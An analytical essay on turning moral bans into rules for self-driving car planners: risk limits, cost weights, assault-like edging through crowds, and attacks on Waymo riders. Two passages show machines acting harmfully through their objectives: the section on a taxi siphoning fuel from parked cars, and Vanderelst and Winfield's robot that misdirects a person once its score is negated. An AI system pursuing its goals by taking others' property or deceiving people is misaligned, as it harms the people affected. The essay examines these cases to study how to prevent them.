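The programmer must also decide whether the limit applies to each choice or to a whole manoeuvre. If each choice may carry a risk of one in a million, a six-second overtaking manoeuvre with sixty choices may carry a risk of up to sixty in a million.

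"Risk" has several definitions. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares the same few trajectories under different measures. One averages over all possible outcomes. Another takes the worst case, however improbable, which brings back the ban on any chance of harm. A third, value at risk, ignores outcomes rarer than a chosen cut-off. The best trajectory depends on the measure and the cut-off, and the paper concludes that none is best under all of them. One of its combinations amounts to capping the probability of a collision at 0.001. If cars made ten million manoeuvres a day at that cap, about 10,000 a day would end in a collision.

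The estimates behind all these limits may also be too inaccurate to enforce them. Geisslinger and colleagues predict other people's movements with a neural network called Watch-and-Learn-Net. Tolksdorf and colleagues tried the same network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and understated the uncertainty of its predictions, especially for the first instants. They replaced its worst predictions with those of a simple model that assumes a constant speed and rate of turn. A planner that relies on overconfident predictions for the next half-second can't reliably distinguish a risk of one in 420 million from one in a million.

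### Jackson and Smith's argument against absolute bans

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith base an argument on the problem of adding up small risks. An absolutist, in their sense, holds that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith ask what this view requires of someone who doesn't know whether the person they might kill is innocent.

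In one example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Someone with a rifle can stop him only by shooting him, but can't be sure whether he means to kill them. If he does, shooting him is legitimate defence of others. If he has no idea what he is doing, he is innocent, and the absolutist says that nobody may shoot him.

If any chance of innocence forbids the shot, almost everything is forbidden, much as the zero limit forbids driving. The absolutist therefore needs a threshold, such as permitting the shot when the chance of innocence is under 5 per cent (the figures here are invented). Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group of ten, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or nearly 8 per cent, so firing both shots is forbidden.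 The theory thus permits each shot but forbids the pair, even though firing each shot means firing both. Jackson and Smith conclude that absolutism has no acceptable way of dealing with uncertainty.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that the ban protects each person separately. Each skier can complain about his own risk of being shot while innocent but cannot add the other's risk to it, so there is no reason to apply the threshold to the pair. For cars, this suggests a cap on the risk to any one person. A woman who meets the fleet twenty times a day, with a one-in-a-million risk of death each time, has about one chance in 137 of being killed in a year, roughly sixty times the average American's risk of dying on the road. A cap per person would forbid that, though the cars would need to account for her earlier encounters.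 But if the fleet meets ten million different people once each day, it still kills ten of them, although nobody has faced more than a one-in-a-million risk. A regulator would surely object to ten deaths a day, but a purely individual cap gives no grounds for that objection.

Another option is to apply the threshold to a whole course of conduct instead of a single act. The two shots then count as one plan, which is forbidden. A car company would have a yearly allowance of risk. This is consistent, but oddly, whether a car may overtake a tractor in December could depend on how much risk the company's other cars took in the spring.

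Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that an absolutist can use expected utility theory, the standard method of weighing outcomes by their probability, if the combined value of minor goods approaches a limit below the value of a life. In a cost function, a certain death might count as 100,000 and delay, however long, as no more than 50,000. Avoiding delay would then never justify a certain death, but saving a few minutes might justify a very small risk of one. This preserves part of the absolutist's conviction but requires choosing two more numbers.

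Jackson and Smith's argument succeeds against a risk threshold applied to single acts, which is also the easiest kind to program. The replies show that a ban on killing can accommodate uncertainty if its risk limit covers more than one manoeuvre, or if the planner also weighs risks below the limit, but none of them justifies a limit of zero.

### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built their planner on the idea that a car distributes risk among the people around it whether or not anybody designs it to. Their work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The planner generates many trajectories, estimates the risk each poses to every road user, groups them by whether they stay within a risk limit, and follows the best-scoring trajectory in the best group.

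It calculates risk as p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For parties A and B, with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

When a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, her speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. Separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, fitted to US crash records, then convert the change in speed into a probability of serious injury. The calculation leaves out age and sex, as official ethics bodies have asked.

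The researchers decline to say whether dying is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, so they count both as serious harm. A car with this planner therefore follows a rule closer to "do not seriously injure" than to "do not kill".

The limit is a number called the maximum acceptable risk. In the paper's example, a car is driving behind some cyclists. Overtaking them would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind, where the risk is acceptable. Unlike a hard constraint, the limit can be exceeded when no trajectory satisfies it. The planner then ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk alone until it has an acceptable trajectory again.

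Within the limit, the planner adds the costs of risk, comfort and progress. The risk part is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight and the other terms are:

- J_B, the average risk to everyone on the scene;
- J_E, the average difference between one person's risk and another's;
- J_M, the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable;
- J_R, a deduction for risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

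These terms can conflict. Suppose a passenger, a cyclist and a van driver face risks of 0, 3 and 0 on one trajectory and 3, 3 and 3 on another, in some tiny unit. The average risk rises from 1 on the first to 3 on the second, while the average difference falls from 2 to 0. With equal weights on J_B and J_E, the two terms add up to 3 on each trajectory, so they don't favour the first, although the second endangers two more people and helps nobody. With slightly more weight on equality, they favour the second. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite a 2023 comment by Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo, who complained that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that they may directly oppose each other.

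The deduction for responsibility is the most contentious term. It is meant partly to discourage people from jumping in front of cars they know will stop. The planner works out where each road user could be while obeying traffic law, and if a possible collision lies outside that area, it discounts that person's risk, though never entirely. Drivers also bear a small share of responsibility just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road. Software with such a rule might have discounted the risk to Herzberg, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that careless pedestrians differ from people running for their lives, and that the car will have only limited information to tell them apart.

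### What the tests found

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally, and compared only the 100 highest risks for each group of road users because most of the others were close to zero.

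The ethical planner left its own passengers at about the same risk as the selfish one, while people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly lower risks. The harm from the simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, except that harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners. The researchers attributed this exception to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

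The experiment supports the modest claim that a planner that counts other people's risk can reduce it while leaving its passengers only slightly worse off. It did not test the responsibility term, which the researchers left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They also didn't recommend a value for the maximum acceptable risk, which they want society to agree on. According to TUM (2023), the university planned to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

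Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same product of probability and harm to train driving software through rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. They trained it to maximise reward while keeping its expected total risk under a limit, and they replayed rare dangerous moments more often so that it would learn from them. A limit on the total partly solves the problem with single manoeuvres, but it would still allow an occasional very dangerous manoeuvre if the rest were safe enough.

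Tolksdorf and colleagues rightly criticise the Munich planner for estimating everybody's risk from the car's own point of view, which neglects what other people can predict. A self-driving car may correctly calculate that it has room to overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in, but the other driver can't see it coming and may react badly. They also say that the planner neglects differences in how badly each party would be hurt, which seems unfair because the formula for Δv gives the lighter party the larger jolt.

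Their own planner can minimise the car's risk (the selfish setting), everyone else's (the altruistic setting), or the average of the two. They ran 683 scenarios seven times each, varying how predictable the car was to others. Compared with the selfish setting, the average setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the average setting did.

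These are percentages of a calculated risk score, and nobody has shown that deaths would fall in proportion. The researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, because hardly any models can estimate this. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, and 547 of the 683 scenarios took place at a T-junction. Still, the result agrees with the Munich one and gives regulators a specific trade-off to consider, which is how much extra danger a passenger should accept to make other people safer.

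### Collisions that nobody can avoid

Most of a planner's decisions about risk concern crashes that will probably not happen. Many engineers say that trolley-style dilemmas, in which someone is bound to be hurt, won't occur. One reason, given by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, is that a car going slowly enough to choose can usually stop, while one going too fast to stop probably has too little control to make a choice.

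Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, doubts this but accepts it for the sake of argument. He replies that imaginary cases can be informative even if they never happen. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles take up no space. This is true of no real gas, but the law still describes real gases well enough to be useful. Similarly, a simplified dilemma can isolate one feature of an act and show whether it matters morally.

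Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he slides into the pedestrians and kills them. If it accelerates into him, he dies and they are unharmed. A car programmed only to minimise harm would have to ram him, but Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, because killing someone is different from letting others die. If Keeling is right, the example shows that harm isn't the only thing that matters, even if no such crash ever happens. He answers the objection that real crashes involve risk by saying that weighing outcomes by their probability is pointless until someone has decided what makes an outcome bad.

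Keeling's argument shows that the cases are relevant, but not how much time engineers should spend on them. The motorcyclist case also shows that a planner can reach an acceptable answer by accident. A planner that ignores collisions between other road users would brake, because it doesn't count the pedestrians at all. If its makers improved it by adding those collisions and gave each death the same weight, it would ram the motorcyclist.

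The doctrine of double effect is an old attempt to say when someone may cause harm for the sake of a greater good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into a program. In their version an action is permissible if:

- it is not forbidden in itself;
- its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount;
- the agent intends only the good effects;
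- the agent intends none of the bad effects;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- the agent would rather not have been in a situation that required the action, if it has bad effects.

The program leaves out the last condition, which requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances.

They tested the program on a case in which a trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, a switch can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. Each death counts as −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5. Switching kills one person and saves two, for a net benefit of 1, so it passes. The program derives the agent's intention from the agent's duty to save the two, and finds no intention to kill the third person. To test whether the third person's death is a means of saving the two, the program removes that person from the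 scenario. Switching would still save the two, so the death is a side effect, and the program permits the switch.

In the other version, the agent can save the two people only by pushing the third in front of the trolley to stop it. His death is therefore a means of saving them, so the program forbids the push, even though one person dies and two are saved in both versions.

Keeling's motorcyclist case shows a weakness in that test. If the motorcyclist were not there, the pedestrians would be safe, because he is the danger to them, so by this test his death would be only a side effect of ramming him. But the car would hit him to stop his slide, so at least the collision is a means of protecting them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is "far from perfect".

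The program is also slow. It took 1.1 seconds to simulate the switch and another 0.49 seconds to run the means test, for a scene with one trolley and three people. A car at 72 kilometres an hour travels about 32 metres in that time. Faster computers will help, but the program also cannot handle uncertainty, which every planner must be able to do.

The doctrine also needs access to the agent's intentions. In the paper's example, two cars have the same options and the same values, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a dog or a person, and each hits the dog. Only the car that didn't want to hit the dog satisfies the doctrine, and an observer couldn't tell the two apart. Software that exposes only its sensor readings and actions can neither satisfy nor violate the doctrine. It is hard to see why a car's intention to kill the dog should matter except as evidence of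 what the car will do when it has a free choice.

### The duty of care that drivers already owe

The engineer Chris Gerdes, who worked with Ford on a proposal for these cases, thinks existing law settles most of them. He explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that drivers owe every other road user a duty of care, which they fulfil by obeying traffic law except when they must break it to avoid a collision. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car and nothing is coming the other way, the car may cross a double yellow line.

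If another car is coming, Gerdes's car may not swerve into its path to avoid a cyclist. It must still do everything its brakes and tyres allow to avoid hitting the cyclist, even if the cyclist caused the emergency. But it must try to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone who was driving properly. It doesn't compare the number of people who might be hurt on each side. Gerdes considers such a comparison ethically dubious and practically impossible, because nobody can predict the injuries well enough in the time available.

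The proposal is attractive for a programmer because it doesn't require ranking lives or knowing anyone's intentions. Gerdes says much of it reduces to ordinary requirements such as following distance and prudent speed. It also treats wrongdoers better than the Munich planner's responsibility term does, since the cyclist's mistake doesn't reduce the protection he is due.

This approach works less well when nobody is at fault. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) had already pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that dilemmas often arise where the law gives no answer or an incomplete one. Gerdes himself mentions mechanical failure and falling trees among the remaining causes of collisions. If the brakes fail and each of the two possible paths has a pedestrian on it, the car owes both pedestrians the same duty and must violate its duty to one of them. Evans and colleagues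 propose instead that each person has a claim on the car, which is stronger the worse that person's injury would be. Designers may adjust the claim for the type of road user. This gives an answer in more cases, but designers have to defend the adjustments.

The duty of care also faces the problem of thresholds, because almost any swerve puts someone else at a little risk. Crossing the line is plainly acceptable if the oncoming car is 300 metres away and plainly unacceptable if it is 20 metres away. Between those distances, "without drawing anyone in" has to mean that the risk to the other driver stays below some figure.

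### The numbers behind the ban

In code, then, "do not kill" becomes a group of limits and weights. At a minimum, the people responsible for a car would have to specify:

- the highest risk that one manoeuvre may create for any one person;
- the highest number of deaths to expect from the whole fleet per 100 million miles;
- how much delay justifies a given risk below those limits;
- how much extra risk passengers should bear to protect people outside the car;
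- how much risk a car may put on a bystander to save somebody else;
- how large a margin to add because the car's own estimates may be wrong.

None of these numbers follows from the word "kill". A few have obvious starting points, such as the human death rate for the fleet's total, but someone still has to decide whether matching human drivers is good enough. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation by one of the Munich planner's designers, lists value-laden terms that still need a technical specification.

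A research paper can leave the maximum acceptable risk unspecified, but a company with cars on the road cannot, because the weights in its software imply a figure even if nobody has written one down. In the crude cost function for overtaking a cyclist, a second of delay counts as 1 and hitting someone with certainty counts as 100,000, so the car would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a person to save ten seconds.

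## Do not assault: threats, contact and people who block the car

A car could stay within every limit on the risk of death and still intimidate people. If it rolls up to a man on a crossing and stops with its bumper at his shins, it hardly changes his chance of dying, but he may feel threatened. If a human driver had done this on purpose, a court might agree that it was a threat.

### What the law means by assault and battery

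English law divides what people usually call assault into two offences. Assault is intentionally or recklessly causing someone to expect immediate unlawful force, and battery is intentionally or recklessly applying unlawful force. "Recklessly" means knowing about the risk and taking it without good reason. Neither offence requires an injury, and assault doesn't require fear, because someone can expect a punch without being afraid of it. Definitions vary elsewhere, and some American states merge the two offences.

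In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a leading English case on assault, a driver stopped with a wheel on a constable's foot, possibly by accident. When the constable told him to move, he switched off the engine and left the car there for a while. The court upheld his conviction for assaulting the constable. The case is awkward for programmers, who usually treat stopping as the safe choice when it is unclear what the car should do.

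A car has no mind, so it can't commit either offence. The rule for its planner would have to be something like "Make no movement that would be an assault or a battery if a driver had chosen it." To apply that rule, the software would need to establish four things:

- expectation, meaning whether the person has noticed the car and thinks it is about to touch him;
- consent, which he might give by waving the car on;
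- intent, meaning whether the car is moving in order to make him move;
- lawful excuse, such as self-defence.

Intent is the easiest of these to handle. An engineer could rerun the planner's forecast with the pedestrian standing still. If the car would then hit him, the plan depends on his getting out of the way. But many harmless plans also fail this test, because drivers routinely approach people who are halfway across a road and will finish crossing before the car reaches them.

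Consent is harder to determine. English courts accept that anyone who walks down a busy street consents to some jostling, but they meant contact between people, and pedestrians probably do not agree to being nudged by a bumper. The word "unlawful" also has the open texture that Hart found in "vehicle", so its meaning does not settle every case.

### What sensors can measure instead

The car can measure distances and speeds and record when it sounds the horn. Each of these can stand in for part of the legal test, but each sometimes gives the wrong result.

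| Stand-in | What it measures | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Distance between the car and the person | A woman walks between two cars waiting at a red light, 20 cm from each bumper. Neither car is threatening her. |
| Closing speed | How fast that distance is shrinking | A bus pulls in at 20 km/h towards the people at a stop, who are pleased to see it. |
| Time to collision | Clearance divided by closing speed | At night a car follows a woman home, two metres behind her and at her own pace. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. |
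| Use of the horn | Whether the car gave a warning | The car sounds its horn behind a deaf man. The software records a warning that he never received. |

Combining distance and time helps. A limit on how long a car may stay within three metres of someone walking would cover the car that follows the woman home, but also one stuck behind her in a narrow lane. In *Response to the Law Commissions 'joint preliminary consultation paper' on Automated Vehicles*, Norbury wrote on behalf of the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British road-safety body, that the cars must make vulnerable road users feel safe. His examples of what to avoid were passing close, passing at speed and braking harshly. A car can measure all three, but a car that does none of them may still frighten a pedestrian.

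### Leaving the stadium

A driverless taxi has picked up a passenger near a stadium and has to turn out of a side street just as the match ends. People are crossing the end of the street at a rate of two a second, and the car needs six seconds of empty road to get out. (The figures are invented.)

If the car's rule is "Never move towards a person", it has to wait for a six-second gap. When people arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that any one gap lasts longer than T seconds is e^(−λT). At two people per second, that is e^(−12), or about 6 in a million, so a long enough gap would occur roughly once every 23 hours. At one person every two seconds, such a gap occurs about every 40 seconds. Real crowds move in clumps, which leaves more long gaps than the formula predicts, but the passenger will probably have to wait until most of the crowd has gone.

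The alternative rule, "Edge forward at walking pace," sets too high a speed for a dense crowd. At walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, the taxi needs 95 centimetres to stop, given the half-second response and gentle braking assumed earlier for following another car. People leaving a stadium will pass much closer to the bumper than that, so the car will either keep stopping or touch someone. At half a metre per second it needs only 28 centimetres.

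A planner that counts only harm would barely penalize touching someone. By the Munich planner's formula, a 1,500-kilogram car at walking pace changes a 75-kilogram pedestrian's speed by 1.3 metres per second, compared with 9.5 when the car is doing 10 metres per second. The expected injury at walking pace is small unless she falls under a wheel. But the law can treat pushing her out of the way as a battery even if she isn't bruised.

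### The British consultation on edging through pedestrians

In a joint consultation paper in November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public whether it could ever be acceptable to program a self-driving car to "edge through" pedestrians, so that anyone who didn't move faced some chance of injury. The commissions cited a trial in which pedestrians had knowingly obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours.

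It also quoted a study by Charles Fox and colleagues, who used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. They concluded that a car can't make progress unless there is a credible threat of some collision. In a simple version of the argument, a pedestrian gives way only if

p × H > w

where p is the chance that the car will hit her if she stays put, H is how bad that would be for her, and w is the cost of waiting for the car to pass. If she knows that p is zero, she has no reason to wait. If being hit is a thousand times as bad as waiting, p has to be more than one in a thousand.

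The threat can only influence people who notice it. If 500 people in the stadium crowd are looking at their phones or can't hear the car, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hit, the car will hit one person every two matches on average. The argument also leaves out the many people who let a car through out of courtesy, without any threat. Fox himself acknowledged in his response to the consultation that the car could impose some penalty other than a collision.

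A credible threat also raises a legal problem, because it makes people expect the car to touch them, and causing that expectation without a lawful excuse is an assault. Human drivers often edge through crowds and hardly anyone calls the police, so people evidently accept some version of it. The consultation paper gave examples where they would not, such as a group gathered round a casualty lying in the road. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also forbids drivers to cut across processions or supervised files of schoolchildren.

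The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart published their analysis of the responses in 2019. Of the 125 people and organisations that addressed the question, about 60 were strongly against edging and about 30 argued for it, mostly with restrictions. Many opponents found the idea shocking. Several worried about people who are deaf or blind, or who use wheelchairs and can't quickly get out of the way. John Parkin, a professor, objected that edging implied cars had rights equal to or greater than people's. The driving-software company Wayve thought edging would probably be necessary in most city centres.

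The most useful proposals for a programmer drew distinctions. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately making contact with them, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. To provoke debate, it also suggested that cars could spray water ahead of them, though soaking people might itself count as battery. The Freight Transport Association would let a car edge forward among people who were walking, but not towards people standing still. A car can measure that difference, and the rule works fairly well for the casualty, because the people around an injured man are mostly standing still. But it would also let anyone stop the car indefinitely by standing in front of it.

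Any such rule depends on the car detecting each person separately, and the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart doubted in *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019) that cars could detect pedestrians in a crowd. Like many other respondents, it wanted the car to hand control to a person in the driving seat, but a driverless taxi usually has nobody in that seat.

The two commissions left the question open. They concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation, and encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could discuss road rules. Their review led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. The draft in the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) has ten principles. Under one of them, cars should be "considerate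 around pedestrians", but none mentions edging, so developers who wanted an answer in 2018 would still have to define "considerate" in code. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

### Riders held in blocked cars

People in San Francisco have learned that a driverless car stops for anyone who stands close to it. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith, New York Times, March 2026) describes an attack on Doug Fulop and two other passengers that January. A man screamed at their Waymo, punched its windows and tried to lift it, shouting that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. They called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would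 be safe with the doors locked. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

Griffith also reports earlier cases. In 2024 a man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside, vandals spray-painted another while three women screamed in it, and two men stood in front of Amina Green's taxi and harassed her. A Waymo spokeswoman called Fulop's experience a "rare occurrence" and said support staff had stayed on the phone throughout. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026), Barmann later described another passenger left helpless while someone vandalised the car. In November, police and company officials said a man was trapping the taxis and throwing cartons of eggs at them, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

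Not all of these riders wanted a more assertive car. Fulop stopped using Waymo at night, but Green still felt safer than she had with some human drivers. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes how five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's taxi in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open the doors. He was glad there was no driver, because a driver might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet or phone.

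Some respondents to the British consultation wanted a new offence of obstructing an automated vehicle, but obstructing any vehicle is already a crime, according to the consultation paper. A prosecution may deter others, and the car's cameras would supply good evidence, but it doesn't protect a passenger while someone is still at the car window.

### Whether a car may push past an attacker

SFist asked whether Fulop's car should have tried to get away even at the risk of striking the man. English law lets anyone use reasonable force to defend themselves or another person. The court judges the force by the facts as the defender honestly believed them to be, and allows for decisions made in the heat of the moment. California law is similar but also requires the belief to be reasonable. A taxi driver who pushed slowly past a man trying to break in and kill his passengers would have a good defence.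 Waymo's passengers can't take the wheel, so it seems unfair to give them less protection than they would have in an ordinary taxi. On this argument, a company that removes the driver should protect its passengers as the driver would have.

The first argument against coding this is that a car could mistake someone else for an attacker. Fulop's attacker screamed, hit the windows and tried to lift the car. A father whose child was trapped underneath might do all of those things, and driving off could kill the child. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Current AI models could probably tell a death threat from a plea for help most of the time, but a fleet would need them to be much more reliable.

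Suppose that Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, that someone attacks the car in one ride in 100,000, and that in one ride in 1,000 someone bangs on it for a harmless reason, such as returning a dropped phone. There would be five attacks and 500 harmless incidents a week. If the software recognises 95 per cent of the attackers and mistakes 2 per cent of the others for attackers, the car will push past about five attackers and ten harmless people every week. These rates are invented, but whenever attacks are much rarer than misunderstandings, even a good classifier will often mistake harmless people for attackers.

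Whether force is reasonable also depends on what else the defender could have done. For example, locked doors may be enough protection against fists but not against a hammer. Courts make allowances for panic, but these would hardly apply to a programmer who chose the car's response in advance.

None of this is a reason for a car to stay put when it has a clear way out. It could reverse or pull round the attacker without touching anyone, and a rule allowing that needs only clearances and speeds. Where moving would risk contact, a person could decide during the incident if it lasts long enough. Emergency behaviour is usually decided in advance because nobody has time to decide during the emergency, but Fulop's incident lasted six minutes. That was long enough for a member of Waymo's staff to look through the cameras, talk to the passengers and take responsibility for moving the car or leaving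 it where it was. That person could still make a mistake, but could at least ask whether there was a child under the car.

### Why this ban is harder to write than the ban on killing

A regulator can check a limit on deaths or injuries against what happens on the road. The UK Government's 2026 consultation on safety principles, for example, cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. But crash records don't count people who stepped back because a car frightened them, so engineers have no similar figure to help them correct a badly chosen clearance or speed.

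Better records would not remove the main difficulty, which is that the same physical movement can be an assault in one case and not in another. The chance that it will kill someone depends on masses, speeds and positions, whatever anybody thinks about it. A car creeping at half a metre per second towards a woman standing in the road might be approaching someone who has just waved it forward and is about to step aside, or someone who is standing guard over a friend who has collapsed. Clearance, closing speed and time to collision are identical in both cases. A human driver would see the difference at once from her face and hands, which is probably why "do not assault" seems as plain a rule as "do not kill".

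## Refuel, do not siphon: options that never need a rule, and when they start to

Nearly everyone can see that siphoning petrol from a parked car is theft, without having to read anyone's face. A driverless taxi needs no rule against it only because it has no hose. New equipment could make a rule necessary even if nobody changed the moral code.

### Four ways an act stays undone

A car might never do some unwanted thing because it physically cannot, because its planner never generates the option, because a rule forbids it, or because the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. These cases look the same to a bystander, but something different would have to change in each before the car did it.

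| Why the act stays undone | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The car cannot do it | Siphoning without a hose | New equipment, or a person willing to help |
| The planner never generates it | Taking a short cut along a railway line | A planner that searches more widely |
| A rule forbids it | Passing a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare | Someone removes the rule, or one of its predicates gives the wrong answer |
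| It costs too much | Pulling out in front of an oncoming van | A change in the weights or the circumstances |

For siphoning, the first two reasons in the table both apply to present cars.

An act avoided only because of its drawbacks is much closer to happening. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with two humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall. One played a person who had to choose between a correct button and a wrong one. The other had the correct answer and could do five things: stay where it was, walk to either button, or point to either button. Its body could presumably have done much else, such as walking out of the arena, but its software generated only those five options.

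The helper robot predicted where each of its possible actions would leave the person, and gave a higher score the farther that was from the wrong button. When she headed for the wrong button, it pointed her to the right one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code to put a minus sign in front of the score. The robot now left her alone when she headed for the wrong button, and pointed her to the wrong one when she headed for the right one. Misdirecting her had always been one of its five options. In another version, that line scored only the robot's own position, and the robot went to the right button itself, whatever she was doing.

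### Giving the planner the option

Suppose a company fits its petrol taxis with a robotic arm so they can fill up at unstaffed stations. The arm can also open a parked car's tank and draw fuel from it. The company gives the taxis a planner that searches for any way to get fuel and treats one dollar as equal to one minute. The figures here are invented.

| Option | Minutes | Dollars | Cost with no rule on property | Cost with a penalty of 100 for taking property |
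|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station nearby | 12 | 40 | 52 | 52 |
| Siphon from a parked car | 6 | 0 | 6 | 106 |
| Station two hours away | 120 | 40 | 160 | 160 |

With no rule on property, siphoning easily scores better than driving to a station, because the formula the engineers gave the taxi leaves out the owner's loss, even though they never told it to steal. With a penalty of 100 for siphoning, the taxi goes to the nearby station. If the nearest station is two hours away and the taxi has enough fuel to reach it, siphoning scores better again. The two options tie when the station is 66 minutes away, since 66 + 40 = 106, which is the total for siphoning with the penalty.

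A high fuel price or a passenger in enough of a hurry can also lead the taxi to siphon. Even next door to a station, it would siphon if filling up there cost more than $94. If the company lets customers pay for speed and values each minute of their time at $11, using the nearby station costs $172 in total and siphoning costs $166.

The penalty of 100 exists only in the taxi's software, so it doesn't repay the owner of the parked car for the $40 of fuel they lost. It also still allows siphoning when the benefit is large enough. A hard constraint would remove siphoning before the planner compared options, so the taxi would drive for two hours instead. If it didn't have enough fuel for that, it would need another permitted option, such as parking and calling the company. Programmers who add a prohibition therefore have to check which options remain.

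A large enough penalty for siphoning begins to look like a prohibition. At 10,000, the taxi would drive for almost a week before it siphoned to save time. But the cost function for overtaking a cyclist counted hitting someone with certainty as 100,000, and on that scale the taxi would siphon to avoid a one-in-ten chance of running someone over, which many people would approve of. So a high penalty stops the taxi from stealing for a minor reason but still lets it steal for a serious one, which may be what its designers want. However, it also lets the taxi steal when enough minor benefits add up, such as a slightly earlier arrival for each of 10,000 customers.

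People don't normally calculate whether a theft is worthwhile. The University of Michigan's *Beyond Asimov* uses the chance to pocket a dropped wallet as an example of where a simple rule is needed, because there is no time for a cost-benefit analysis. Lack of time is a weak reason for a planner that already compares its options several times a second. A better reason is that a man who leaves the wallet because it holds only $20, but would take it if it held $500, isn't following a rule against theft.

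### Cars that improvise

In the example, the company deliberately gave the planner a new option. Selmer Bringsjord and Atriya Sen argued in 2016 that carmakers will end up doing this unintentionally. They reasoned that a carmaker wants an intelligent car, and that intelligence requires a kind of creativity. A creative car is autonomous to some degree, and powerful in that it can do great good or great harm. Its maker must therefore ensure that it never does what is forbidden, and Bringsjord and Sen thought that only formal logic built into the car's operating system could do this.

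The creativity Bringsjord and Sen had in mind is named after MacGyver, a television secret agent who uses objects for purposes their makers never intended. In his first episode, he lifts a steel beam by knotting a fire hose beneath it and turning on the water. Bringsjord and Sen use an old puzzle to support the link between this creativity and intelligence. Someone has to light a lamp, but there is a gap in the wiring, and the only tool is a screwdriver, supplied for tightening the terminals. The solution is to bridge the gap with the screwdriver's metal shaft. A robot that tightened the terminals, gave up, and kept failing at similar puzzles wouldn't count as intelligent.

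That seems right for a robot advertised as generally intelligent, but it doesn't show that a taxi company wants such a machine. The company could reply that it wants a car that drives well and calls for help when it is stuck, whether or not that counts as general intelligence.

Bringsjord and Sen's stronger evidence is a drive Bringsjord made down a steep, icy hill in Troy, New York. His car slid into a snowbank, and he could neither back up nor drive down normally. So about every fifteen feet he steered into the kerb and the snow to stop, then steered out and went on. A car that could only wait would have stayed on the hill. Companies will want cars that can handle such hills, and each such improvement gives the car more options.

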